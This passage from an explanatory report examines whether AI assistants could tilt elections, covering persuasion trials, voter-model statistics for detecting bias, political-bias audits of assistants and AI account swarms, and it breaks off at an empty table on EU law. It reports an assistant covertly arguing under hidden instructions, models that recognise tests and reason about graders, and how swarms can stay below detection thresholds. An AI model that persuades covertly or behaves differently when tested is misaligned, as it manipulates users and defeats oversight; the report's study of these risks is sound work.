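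The net shifts resembled those from deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it with one another and with experts. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly desirable. They found no reliable difference between the six models. Because they measured opinions right after the chat, the study doesn't show whether the changes last.

In the week before Britain's 2024 election, 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. In the study's trials with 2,858 people, chatbots improved political knowledge as much as searching the web did.

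Even accurate chatbot answers can shift opinion in one direction. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a study in which 1,912 people read summaries of historical events. Those who read a chatbot's version became slightly more liberal than those who read Wikipedia's.

The trial by Velez and colleagues comes closest to the covert influence people fear, because it combined secret instructions with everyday use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, the assistant was instructed to argue against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the same assistant without this instruction, and some of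 them had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open chat by 0.36. If participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The estimate of 1 point is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

This is partly because the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and added features to create more. Passing remarks were also much weaker than sustained argument. Among people who received the arguments because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of that of the open chat.

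Participants with the altered assistant were also somewhat more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

### Could this reverse a 51–49 split?

Suppose that blue leads red by 51% to 49%. Red draws level when one in 51 of blue's voters switches, which is about 2% of them. Let r be the proportion of blue's voters whom an assistant reaches, d the proportion of those who switch, and p the proportion of the effect that remains on the day of the vote. Red needs

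r × d × p > 2%

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

For p, Velez and colleagues provide a rough figure. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. The table gives the reach that red would need with each measured effect:

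| Influence | Blue voters reached who switch (d) | Reach needed if they vote at once | Reach needed after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, basic income | 1% | impossible | impossible |
| Pro-Trump chat, United States | 1.5% | impossible | impossible |
| Pro-Harris chat, United States | 3.9% | 50% | 84% |
| Larger effects in Canada and Poland | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Open argument, basic income | 21% | 9% | 16% |

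The candidate figures equate a one-point shift in preference with one voter in a hundred switching, which is only approximate. In the basic income trial, the open chat moved opinion by about 12% of the scale's length but changed 21% of the hypothetical votes.

Open persuasion could therefore reverse a close result if it reached enough of the right people, but hidden persuasion of the measured strength would not be enough. Even if every blue voter used the altered assistant for eight weeks, red would gain only about half a point. The confidence interval extends to nearly two points, which would be enough, so the trial doesn't rule out a reversal.

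A longer campaign would probably not make up the difference, because persuasion fades. Weekly surveys in the trial showed no clear growth in red's gain. If 60% of an effect survives three weeks, about 84% survives one week, and the total effect of even a permanent campaign never exceeds about six weeks' worth of new persuasion. Eight weeks then achieve three-quarters of the maximum, and red's gain levels off at about 0.7 points, compared with more than three points in a year if red kept gaining half a point every eight weeks.

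In the voter model, copying between people doesn't add to this expected gain. The amplification factor of 1.9 doesn't apply here either, because it describes a filter on every message people exchange, while the trials measured an assistant's effect on its own users. For a filter with L = 0.3 and m = 0.9, a one-off bias of about half a point would move average opinion by a full point. Nobody has yet tested such a filter on a real network of people.

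Limited reach is also a serious obstacle to open persuasion. In the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. A campaign could use AI to contact voters itself, at an estimated cost of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that traditional methods still reach more people.

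Voters also hear from friends, news media and the other side's campaign. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning about an AI's motives gives some protection.

Rival assistants weaken deliberate manipulation if they push in different directions. If an assistant that favours red reaches 60% of voters and an equally persuasive one that favours blue reaches the other 40%, red keeps only about a third of the gain it would have made without the rival. Competition does much less to reduce unintended biases. The models in the editing experiments came from competing companies and mostly leaned the same way, so a user who switched from one to another would often have met the same bias.

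## What records of opinion can reveal

Among 10,000 evenly split people, a copying bias of 0.1% towards red makes red win 99.3% of the time. An analyst who applied the best possible statistical test to every change of opinion until everyone agreed would still detect the bias in only about a third of cases. In a population of a million, the same bias leaves enough evidence to detect it within two years, but ordinary opinion polls are too small for this.

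### Testing for more than luck

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which describes what the data look like when nothing unusual is going on. For an opinion's share in the voter model, the null hypothesis is neutral drift. Geneticists have the same problem when they want to know whether a gene variant became more common through natural selection or luck. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013) proposed the frequency increment test for this purpose in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*.

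Under neutral drift, the average change in red's share is zero, but the likely size of a change varies. If the share starts at x, its change over r rounds has a variance of about 2x(1 − x)r/N, so changes tend to be larger near an even split and over longer intervals. The test puts all changes on one scale:

Y = (change in share) / √[2x(1 − x)r]

Each Y then has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/N. The analyst doesn't need to know N, because the scatter of the Y values gives an estimate of it. The last step is an ordinary t-test of whether their mean differs from zero. With L changes, a mean of M and a standard deviation of S,

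t = M / (S/√L)

Suppose six yearly counts give the following shares. The intervals are equal, so the unit of time cancels out and r can be set to 1.

| Year | Red's share | Change | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 52% | +2 points | 0.028 |
| 2 | 51% | −1 point | −0.014 |
| 3 | 54% | +3 points | 0.042 |
| 4 | 55% | +1 point | 0.014 |
| 5 | 57% | +2 points | 0.028 |

The mean of Y is 0.0198 and its standard deviation is 0.0215, so t is 2.07. With five changes, luck alone gives a value at least this far from zero in about 11% of series, so by the usual 5% standard, a gain of seven points in five years does not count as evidence of a bias. If the shares had risen by the same total but more steadily, at 50, 51, 53, 54, 56 and 57%, t would be 5.7, and luck alone would give a value at least that far from zero in only 0.5% of series.

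The test needs at least three observations. A single large change between two observations could come from a strong bias or from a lot of drift in a small population, and there is no way to tell which from those two observations alone.

### When the test misses a bias

Feder and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 and found that the test had substantial power once sN was above 10, but lost it when the bias was very strong. A weak bias hardly changes the share during the observed period, while a very strong one brings consensus so early that most of the record is flat. For a series that starts at 50% and lasts T rounds, they estimate that any such test works best for a bias of about 2.9/T. If each person copies once a week, a ten-year series is best for detecting a bias of 0.6%, and detecting a bias of 0.1% calls for a 57-year series.

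Much of the practical experience with the test outside biology comes from studies of language change. Newberry and colleagues applied it to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", and found evidence of selection for only six. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis but grouped the same 200 years of text into periods in 13 different ways. Most groupings showed evidence of selection for between three and seven verbs, though not always the same ones. "Sneak" showed such evidence in almost every grouping that gave each period a similar number of examples, but in none that used periods of equal length.

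An analyst of opinion polls would face the same choice between weekly, monthly and yearly averages, and that choice could determine whether they find a bias. Karjus and colleagues also show that a series can pass the test as a whole when neither half passes alone, and that strong selection for one variant followed by strong selection for its rival looks like drift. A successful campaign followed by an equally successful response would therefore also look like drift.

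Later methods solve some of these problems. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network on simulated series, and its results depended much less on the grouping. But it rarely detected weak biases. In simulated populations of 1,000 observed for 200 generations, the network detected a bias of 0.1% in 10% of series, and the frequency increment test detected it in 6%. Both rates are barely above the methods' false-positive rates, which were 6.4% and 5.2% respectively.

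After the launch of a new assistant, an analyst would want something closer to a test for a sudden change in the bias. In *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, Guerrero Montero and Blythe (2023) jointly estimate the strength of the bias, the amount of drift and the date of any sudden change. They tried this on Spanish books, where a 1911 spelling reform removed the accent from four one-letter words. The method dated the start of the change to 1910. When they assumed a constant bias from 1850 to 2000, they found no significant bias.

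That reform had a very large effect, an estimated bias of 45% per year. The method needs more data to detect smaller breaks. In simulated populations of 2,000 observed for 20 generations, it detected a new bias of about 6% only half the time. The smallest detectable break shrinks roughly with the square root of both the population size and the length of the series.

### How much evidence a bias leaves

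How much better a cleverer method could do depends on how much evidence the record contains, which can be calculated for a complete graph. Suppose an analyst sees every switch until consensus and compares the hypothesis of no bias with that of a copying bias s towards red. The probability that a switch goes towards red is 1/2 without the bias and (1 + s/2)/2 with it. Each switch towards red therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a bias by 1 + s/2, and each switch away multiplies them by 1 − s/2. Updates without a switch are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they leave the odds unchanged.

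Statisticians measure evidence of this kind in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If the bias is real, the average switch contributes

(1 + s/2)/2 × ln(1 + s/2) + (1 − s/2)/2 × ln(1 − s/2) ≈ s²/8 nats

The number of switches follows from how far red has to go. Each switch adds s/2 red agents on average. If red starts with a share x and wins with probability W, it gains N(W − x) agents on average by the time of consensus, which takes 2N(W − x)/s switches. Multiplying the two results gives

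evidence = (sN/4) × (W − x) nats

so the evidence is sN/4 times the rise in red's win probability. In the opening example, sN is 10 and W − x is 0.493, so the record contains about 1.2 nats. An analyst who began by thinking a bias as likely as not would typically end up 77% sure of it. More than half of the evidence is simply the fact that red won.

The rest of the evidence for a bias is how quickly red won. An unbiased population of 10,000 needs 25 million switches on average to reach consensus from an even split, and a biased one needs fewer. The best test therefore reports a bias if red wins within a set number of switches. With a limit of 6.5 million, it gives a false alarm in 5% of unbiased populations. The table gives the share of biased populations that this test detects.

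| sN | Red wins | Evidence | Bias detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.03 nats | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.5 nats | 15% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 1.2 nats | 34% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 2.5 nats | 79% |
| 27 | practically 100% | 3.4 nats | 95% |

An error rate of 5% in each direction thus requires sN to be about 27. A common rule of thumb would put it at about 43, because it assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution, in which case error rates of 5% require 5.4 nats. That assumption is roughly right for a record of fixed length, but 27 is correct for a record that runs to consensus, because the time to consensus is also informative.

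An influence can therefore decide the outcome and still escape detection, but only within a limited range. Red wins at least 95% of the time once sN reaches about 6, and the analyst can reliably recognise the bias once sN reaches about 27. For 10,000 people, those values correspond to biases of 0.06% and 0.27%. This is the most favourable case for the analyst, who sees every switch and knows that the only alternative to a bias is neutral drift.

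### A million people and a poll of a thousand

In a large population, the record provides evidence of a nudge long before the outcome is settled. Near an even split, about half the population switches in each round, so the record gains s²N/16 nats of evidence per round. With a million people and s = 0.001, it reaches 5.4 nats after 87 rounds, or 20 months if each person copies someone once a week. By then Red has gained only about two percentage points, and it takes another 40 years to reach 90%.

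A vote within the first year is more vulnerable to the bias. Over 52 rounds, the bias raises red's expected share by 1.3 points, while random drift typically moves the share by 0.5. From an even start, red would therefore nearly always win the vote. A full count at the beginning and end of the year would detect the bias in about 82% of cases, with a 5% false alarm rate.

Pollsters sample opinions rather than counting a million of them each year. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 points near an even split, and the difference between two such polls has a standard error of 2.2 points. Using two polls instead of two full counts lowers the detection rate from 82% to 14%. The polls would need about 19,000 people each for sampling error to be as small as the drift. Polling 1,000 people every week reduces the standard error of the year's trend to about 0.8 points, assuming that chance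 is the only source of error, which is rarely true of real polls.

Better measurement does not remove the effect of news. If shared events typically move red's share by two points in a year, the frequency increment test counts those moves as extra drift, as if the population had about 61,000 people instead of a million. Even with perfect yearly counts, the analyst would then need more than 30 years to accumulate 5.4 nats of evidence about a bias of 0.1%, and by then red would have about 85% of the population.

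Pooling helps with both problems, because evidence from independent records adds up. Feder and colleagues pooled data from competitions between yeast strains. Each competition had only two measurements, too few for the test, so they combined at least three repetitions for each population. They then detected selection in all populations that had evolved at the two largest sizes and in about a third of those at the smallest.

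For opinion, different topics could serve as the repetitions. If an assistant leans by 0.1% on 27 topics and the news about each is unrelated to the news about the others, one year of data on all 27 contains as much evidence as those three decades of data on one topic. The analyst has to know beforehand which way opinion on each topic should move, and testing the assistant could show this. Regions are less useful as repetitions because national news reaches all of them. Comparing regions where many people use the assistant with regions where few do would remove the effect of this shared news, but such regions also differ in age, education and much else.

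### Different causes, same record

An analyst who has established that something favours red may still be unable to tell what it is, because committed agents, a broadcaster, an AI assistant and people's own reasons can all produce the same record. Khalil and colleagues derive an exact equivalence between committed agents and unprompted switching, which holds even when the two sides are unequal. For example, suppose one population has 10,000 ordinary people who copy one another, 60 agents committed to red and 40 committed to blue. A second has the same 10,000 people but no committed agents. Its people switch unprompted, to red once in 168 rounds and to blue once in 252, and copy 1% less often. The number of red supporters rises and falls with exactly the same probabilities in both populations.

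An analyst can in principle distinguish a copying bias from committed agents, but only after opinion has moved a long way. Among 10,000 people, a 0.1% bias toward red and five agents committed to red push equally hard when opinion is evenly split. At 80% red, the bias pushes 1.6 times as hard as the committed agents.

A snapshot of opinion contains less information than a series over time, because different processes can produce the same long-run distribution. *Opinion models, data, and politics* (Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole family of processes that do so. The distribution depends only on the ratio between the rate of going from k red supporters to k + 1 and the rate of going back. Multiplying both rates by the same number changes how often the population moves between the two states, but not the fraction of time it spends in each. Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues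 fitted four models to election results from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and two with different mechanisms fitted well. In both, each individual influence was weak.

Records of individual people are more informative, but still limited. Vojnovic and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes*, study how to infer who copies whom from everyone's opinions over time. An update is informative only if the person's contacts hold different opinions, which is rare near consensus. If 10,000 people stand in a line and the first ten hold red, on the order of 100 of them take part in an informative exchange before consensus. The analyst therefore needs several separate runs. When people also change their opinions independently, opinions stay mixed and one long run is enough, so independent judgement makes a small influence easier to study, though it also weakens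 that influence.

Even complete public records can mislead if people also have private views. *Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gives two versions of a two-person example that produce the same public opinions, even though one person's private influence on the other is negative in one version and positive in the other.

Seeing the encounters themselves would help far more. In the opening example, if the bias comes from ignoring one blue opinion in a thousand, people who hold red meet blue about 2,500 times in the first round and ignore it two or three times. Under pure copying, they would never ignore it. Real people often ignore opinions, so an analyst would have to compare how often they accept each side. That comparison would still measure the bias directly rather than through its effects.

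### A century of county votes

Braha and de Aguiar (2016), in *Voting Contagion*, tried to separate copying from outside influence in US presidential elections from 1920 to 2012. They modelled each county as a group of voters who copy both one another and committed agents called "fixed nodes". The fixed nodes stand for everything that affects a vote independently of other voters, including mass media, the candidates' qualities and party loyalty.

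The method uses how much results vary between a state's counties. If a county's 20,000 voters each had an independent 50% chance of voting Democratic, its Democratic share would typically differ from the average by only 0.35 points. Copying makes voters move together and widens the spread, while fixed nodes limit it. A typical deviation of ten points implies about 24 fixed nodes. The variance is then 800 times what independent voters would produce, and this ratio is the researchers' index of social influence.

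The model's predicted distribution of results passed a standard statistical test in 95% of combinations of state and election. The index rose over the century and was much higher from 1984 to 2012 than before. Braha and de Aguiar conclude that voters had come to depend more on one another and less on party loyalty and partisan media.

That conclusion depends on all counties in a state having the same outside influences. If liberals move to cities and conservatives leave them, the counties grow apart and the index rises, even if nobody copies anybody. A good fit doesn't rule this out, because many mechanisms produce a bell-shaped spread of results.

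The method also could not single out a manipulator. Suppose the 24 fixed nodes are evenly divided and an AI assistant with the same lean everywhere adds two more on the Democratic side. The average Democratic share would rise to 53.8% and the typical deviation would fall from 10 points to 9.6, but a popular candidate would have the same effect.

### Comparing the count with the polls

Another approach compares an official result with how voters said they voted. *Effect of influence in voter models* (Paul, Roy and Deb, 2022) presents such a test for election interference. Despite the title, its voters choose independently instead of copying one another, and interference then switches some of the votes from one candidate to the other. The test uses an exit poll to estimate the original split and determine whether the interference probably changed the winner.

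In the second round of Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the official loser had 54.6% in the exit poll but 48.5% in the count. The test indicates interference. Independent evidence supports this, since the Supreme Court annulled the result and the candidate won the repeat election with 52%.

The test also flags Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Nevada in the 2016 US election. In the first three, the polls had Clinton ahead and Trump won, while in Nevada it was the other way round. Paul and colleagues cite the fact that recounts took place in these states as support for their findings. But the recounts in Wisconsin and Nevada changed little, and a state audit in Michigan attributed the irregularities in Detroit to mistakes by poll workers.

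Unrepresentative polls are a more likely explanation. The researchers combined polls taken at different times and treated them as a single random sample, which for Michigan had 214,280 respondents. A sample that large has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so if the polls overstated Clinton's support by two points, the test would indicate near-certain interference even if there had been none.

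The test has a more basic limitation when manipulation happens through AI assistants, because it only detects votes that differ from voters' intentions. Someone an assistant has persuaded to vote for red will also tell the pollster so, and the poll will match the vote count.

### From a bias to its cause

An estimated bias combines everything that favours one option. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* about words, which may be favoured for their prestige, ease of pronunciation or simpler grammar. To narrow down the cause, they compared groups of words that differ in one suspected cause. Regular past tenses are grammatically simpler, but some repeat a consonant, which makes them harder to pronounce. Comparing verbs with and without the repetition, they found that ease of pronunciation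 tended to outweigh grammatical simplicity.

The same approach has linked a change in human speech to AI. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. The researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words, to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, speakers said "delve" more often than this estimate. When the researchers repeated the procedure with other words as a check, few departed as far from their estimates (p = 0.01).

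This worked because the release had a known date and the words were distinctive. Political opinions are not distinctive in this way, since millions of people held each of them before any chatbot existed. A new model's release may also coincide with an election campaign or an economic shock, which could also shift opinions.

Even if an analyst could trace a bias to an assistant, the bias might not be manipulation. Opinion will also move steadily towards red if red has the better arguments and the assistant reports them accurately.

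## What testing the assistants can reveal

Researchers can ask an assistant the same question 20,000 times, then change a single word and start again. They can't rerun an election, and its result depends on news, luck and voters' own reasons as well as any manipulation. About 19,600 independent replies are enough to detect that an assistant favours red 51% of the time instead of 50%. Such tests can find biases far too small for polls to detect, but they don't measure how the replies affect readers' opinions.

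### How many replies a test needs

Suppose that every reply favours either red or blue, and that a neutral assistant would favour each half the time. In a sample of n replies, the share that favours red has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, the test reports a tilt if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To detect a true tilt d in 80% of cases, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

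n = (2.8 × 0.5/d)² ≈ 1.96/d²

Detecting a tilt of five points takes about 780 replies, detecting one point takes 19,600, and detecting a tenth of a point takes about 2 million. A company that serves a billion users can easily generate 2 million replies, but an outside researcher has to pay for them.

The formula assumes independent replies. Asking one question 19,600 times shows only how the assistant answers that question, and its replies to a slightly different wording might tilt the other way. Researchers need to ask many different questions to learn about a whole topic.

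A one-point tilt in replies also has a different effect from a 1% copying bias. If people take some of their opinions from an assistant that answers "red" 51% of the time, the assistant acts like a group of committed agents, 51% of whom hold red. It pulls red's share towards 51% and no further, whereas a copying bias in the basic model has no such limit.

For a tool that alters messages between people, s is roughly the share of exchanges it affects multiplied by the relative advantage it gives red in them. If it edits a tenth of all messages and makes readers 1% less likely to accept the blue ones among them, s is 0.1%. Only an experiment on readers can measure the relative advantage.

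### Asking for both sides

The simplest test is to give an assistant the same request twice, once for each side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair concerns the health policies of the Democrats and the Republicans. An AI grader judges whether the two replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven.

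Four of the six models in the 2025 test scored between 94% and 97%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for the previous model, in the system card released with the new model in September 2026. Anthropic tested both models without its system prompt, the standing instructions its app adds to every conversation. The newer model also refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1%.

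These scores mean that about 23 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven for the newer model and 69 for the older one. The effect in the voter model depends on which side got the worse replies. If the worse replies in the 69 pairs were split evenly between the sides, their effects largely cancel across many users. If blue got the worse reply in all 69, the assistant favours red but gets the same even-handedness score.

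The grader is another source of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 test, and GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But the remaining 8%, where the two models disagreed, is a larger share than most of the tested models failed, so small differences between the top scores mean little. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but avoided the request.

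OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader checks the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Replies stayed close to neutral on mildly worded questions and were most biased on emotionally charged ones, especially those with liberal wording.

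OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so if 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got ten replies a week, 0.01% would be 1.2 million replies a week. Some of these would cancel out between users on opposite sides.

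OpenAI left web search out of its test, which is a serious gap for elections. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterms. When a model searches, the choice of sources can tilt its answer even if it treats both sides alike.

An outside test that did cover sources gave much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 90% of the answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. These results are consistent with the laboratories' scores, because an answer can contain an error or rely on a poor source without favouring either side.

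### Comparing a text with its original

An assistant's edits are easier to test than its answers, because testers can compare them with the writer's original text. An edit is neutral if it leaves the opinion expressed in the text unchanged, so testers don't have to decide what a balanced view of abortion would be.

The editing experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues show how to distinguish directional bias from exaggeration. For each topic, they drew equal numbers of posts for and against, up to 200 of each. If a model moves a favourable post from 0.7 to 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1 and an unfavourable one from 0.3 to 0.2, it has made both more extreme, but the average change is zero. If it moves both up by 0.1, the average change is 0.1, which is a directional bias. The researchers also used three wordings of each instruction and generated five edits per wording, so that one odd wording or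 edit would not decide the result.

Asking a model for its opinion takes less work than testing its edits, but it is a weak substitute. The correlation between stated opinions and editing bias in these experiments was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in editing bias.

### A bias traced to one instruction

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks xAI's Grok for background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited its responses to posts about abortion. They sent Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, with the instructions that X has published for the feature. They collected five replies per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, and GPT-5.4 classified the resulting 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

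For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues define support bias as the difference between the two rates of support. They estimate it at 0.24, or 24 percentage points in favour of pro-life posts, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed each in turn and repeated the test. One guideline is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically unfashionable). Including it raised support bias by 0.20, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The other guidelines mainly changed how many claims were neutral.

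The second result is stronger evidence than the first. Pro-life and pro-choice posts differ in many ways, and the pro-life ones in this sample may have made claims that were easier to support, which could explain part of the 0.24. Such differences cannot explain the effect of the guideline, because the researchers compared replies to the same posts with and without it.

The audit could reliably detect only a support bias of about 20 points or more. Claims about the same post tend to resemble one another, and judging by the width of the interval, the 1,170 claims carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Finding a one-point bias in the same way would take about 33,000 posts. A bias of several points could therefore remain undetected after X removed the guideline.

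All the posts date from 2016 and concern one topic. The researchers accessed Grok through xAI's developer interface, and the live feature may behave differently. An AI judge classified the claims, which adds its own errors.

If readers open an explanation for 5% of the posts they read, and a supportive explanation makes them 10% more likely to accept the post, then the resulting copying bias s is about 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.24, or 0.12%. The 0.24 comes from the audit, but the other two numbers are guesses, and the result depends just as much on them.

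### Trials on people

A randomised trial can measure the effect on readers directly, but it costs much more. If people normally accept half of blue messages, an editing tool that makes them 1% less likely to do so lowers acceptance to 49.5%. Detecting that difference with the usual error rates takes about 157,000 readers in each of two groups, so each group would be twice the size of the largest persuasion experiment so far.

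Existing trials can therefore detect only much larger effects. With yes-or-no answers, a trial the size of the one by Hewitt and colleagues can reliably detect a difference of about five points. Asking people to rate their opinions before and after the chat makes smaller differences detectable, but the researchers divided participants among six models and 12 topics, leaving an average of 57 people for each combination. Their failure to find differences between models is therefore weak evidence that the models are alike.

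The net shifts in opinion resembled those from deliberative polls among participants who discussed policy, but not among those who talked about travel. The spread of opinion grew after people discussed policy with a model, though not clearly more than in the travel group, whereas it shrank after a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a model could match the polls' outcomes by quite different means, and they advise developers against training models to reproduce those outcomes.

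### Who decides what is neutral

An assistant's answer has no original text to compare it with, so any test of answers needs a definition of neutrality. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Fortune (2025) reported that the company published its test while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against what it calls "woke AI".

One way to define neutrality is by whether users perceive a slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked people to judge the slant of models' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many models give answers that more users trusted. An advantage of this definition is that no company or government sets the standard. But neutrality then depends on who is judging, and if most people are wrong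 about a fact, an accurate answer will seem slanted to them.

Equal treatment has a similar problem, because when the evidence strongly favours one side, equally persuasive replies for both sides give the weaker case more help than it deserves. A test can show that an assistant's replies changed when its maker changed its instructions, as with Grok, but deciding which version was neutral takes a separate argument.

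### What a test can miss

An assistant may answer researchers differently than it answers other people. ChatGPT's answers about elections can depend on who asks and on its memory of earlier conversations, but most tests use accounts with no history. Anthropic's paired prompts each test a single question and reply, so they would not detect a bias that develops over a long conversation.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If an assistant tilts its replies in one conversation in 10,000, then 2,000 test conversations have an 82% chance of containing no example. If it tilts them only in the week before an election, or only for users in one region, tests at other times or in other regions won't reveal it. A company can also change the assistant's instructions after a test. Auditors would need to repeat tests on a schedule that the company doesn't know, using accounts with realistic histories.

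Some models can also recognise when somebody is testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks reasoning in which the model considers how a grader will judge it. It warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. Tests of political bias have the same limit.

Access to the instructions makes an auditor's work much easier. X had published Grok's guidelines, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could identify the one responsible for its support bias. Without the text, they could still have measured the bias, but they could not have removed one guideline at a time to find the cause.

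### Campaigns with many accounts

Testing well-known assistants reveals nothing about a manipulator who runs thousands of fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, written for *Science*) describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. In the voter model, the fake accounts would be committed agents.

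Investigators usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. If 100,000 accounts each share 50 links chosen at random from 10,000, the chance that any of the 5 billion pairs of accounts has at least ten links in common is about one in 6,000, so such a pair deserves investigation. But about 23,000 pairs will have at least five links in common by chance, so a swarm whose accounts have no more than five in common can go undetected. Detection is even harder with real people, because friends and supporters of the same cause share many of the same links.

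Older networks of automated accounts often posted identical text at the same time. Language models can give each account its own style, slang and schedule, which removes much of the similarity that older detectors relied on. The accounts must still promote the same position, but genuine supporters promote it too, so a shared position alone doesn't identify automated accounts.

Detectors can also falsely accuse real people. In the basic model, about 390 committed accounts among a million people could move an evenly split population by one percentage point in a year. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would flag about 350 fake accounts and 10,000 real people. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring with public audits, and optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm. They expect this only to raise attackers' costs, because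 attackers will learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements.

There is little evidence so far of how much such swarms would change opinion. Schroeder and colleagues point out that 1% of users saw 70% of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That operation relied on human staff, and AI could make a similar one cheaper and more persistent.

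Simulations can help test detection methods. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built an artificial social network with up to 100,000 agents. They ran each campaign twice, with and without its operators, and took the difference in the population's opinions as the effect. The system records every post, which agents saw it and how their opinions changed. Researchers could use such records to check whether a detector finds the known operators.

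In these simulations, the researchers choose in advance the rule by which a post changes an agent's opinion, so the size of the effect is not a forecast. Olejnik and colleagues say their measure doesn't estimate real-world persuasion.

Laboratories also test whether their models would help run such a campaign. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time in simulated conversations that imitated the tactics of influence operations. When the company gave models whole campaigns to run without human help, the latest ones refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, two of them completed more than half of the tasks. A manipulator can avoid a company's safeguards by using a model with downloadable weights, so these refusals protect only against misuse of the company's own service.

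### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws bear on these biases. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, with the heaviest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act covers AI models and the systems built on them. The main provisions are:

| Provision | What it requires | In application since |
|---|---|---|
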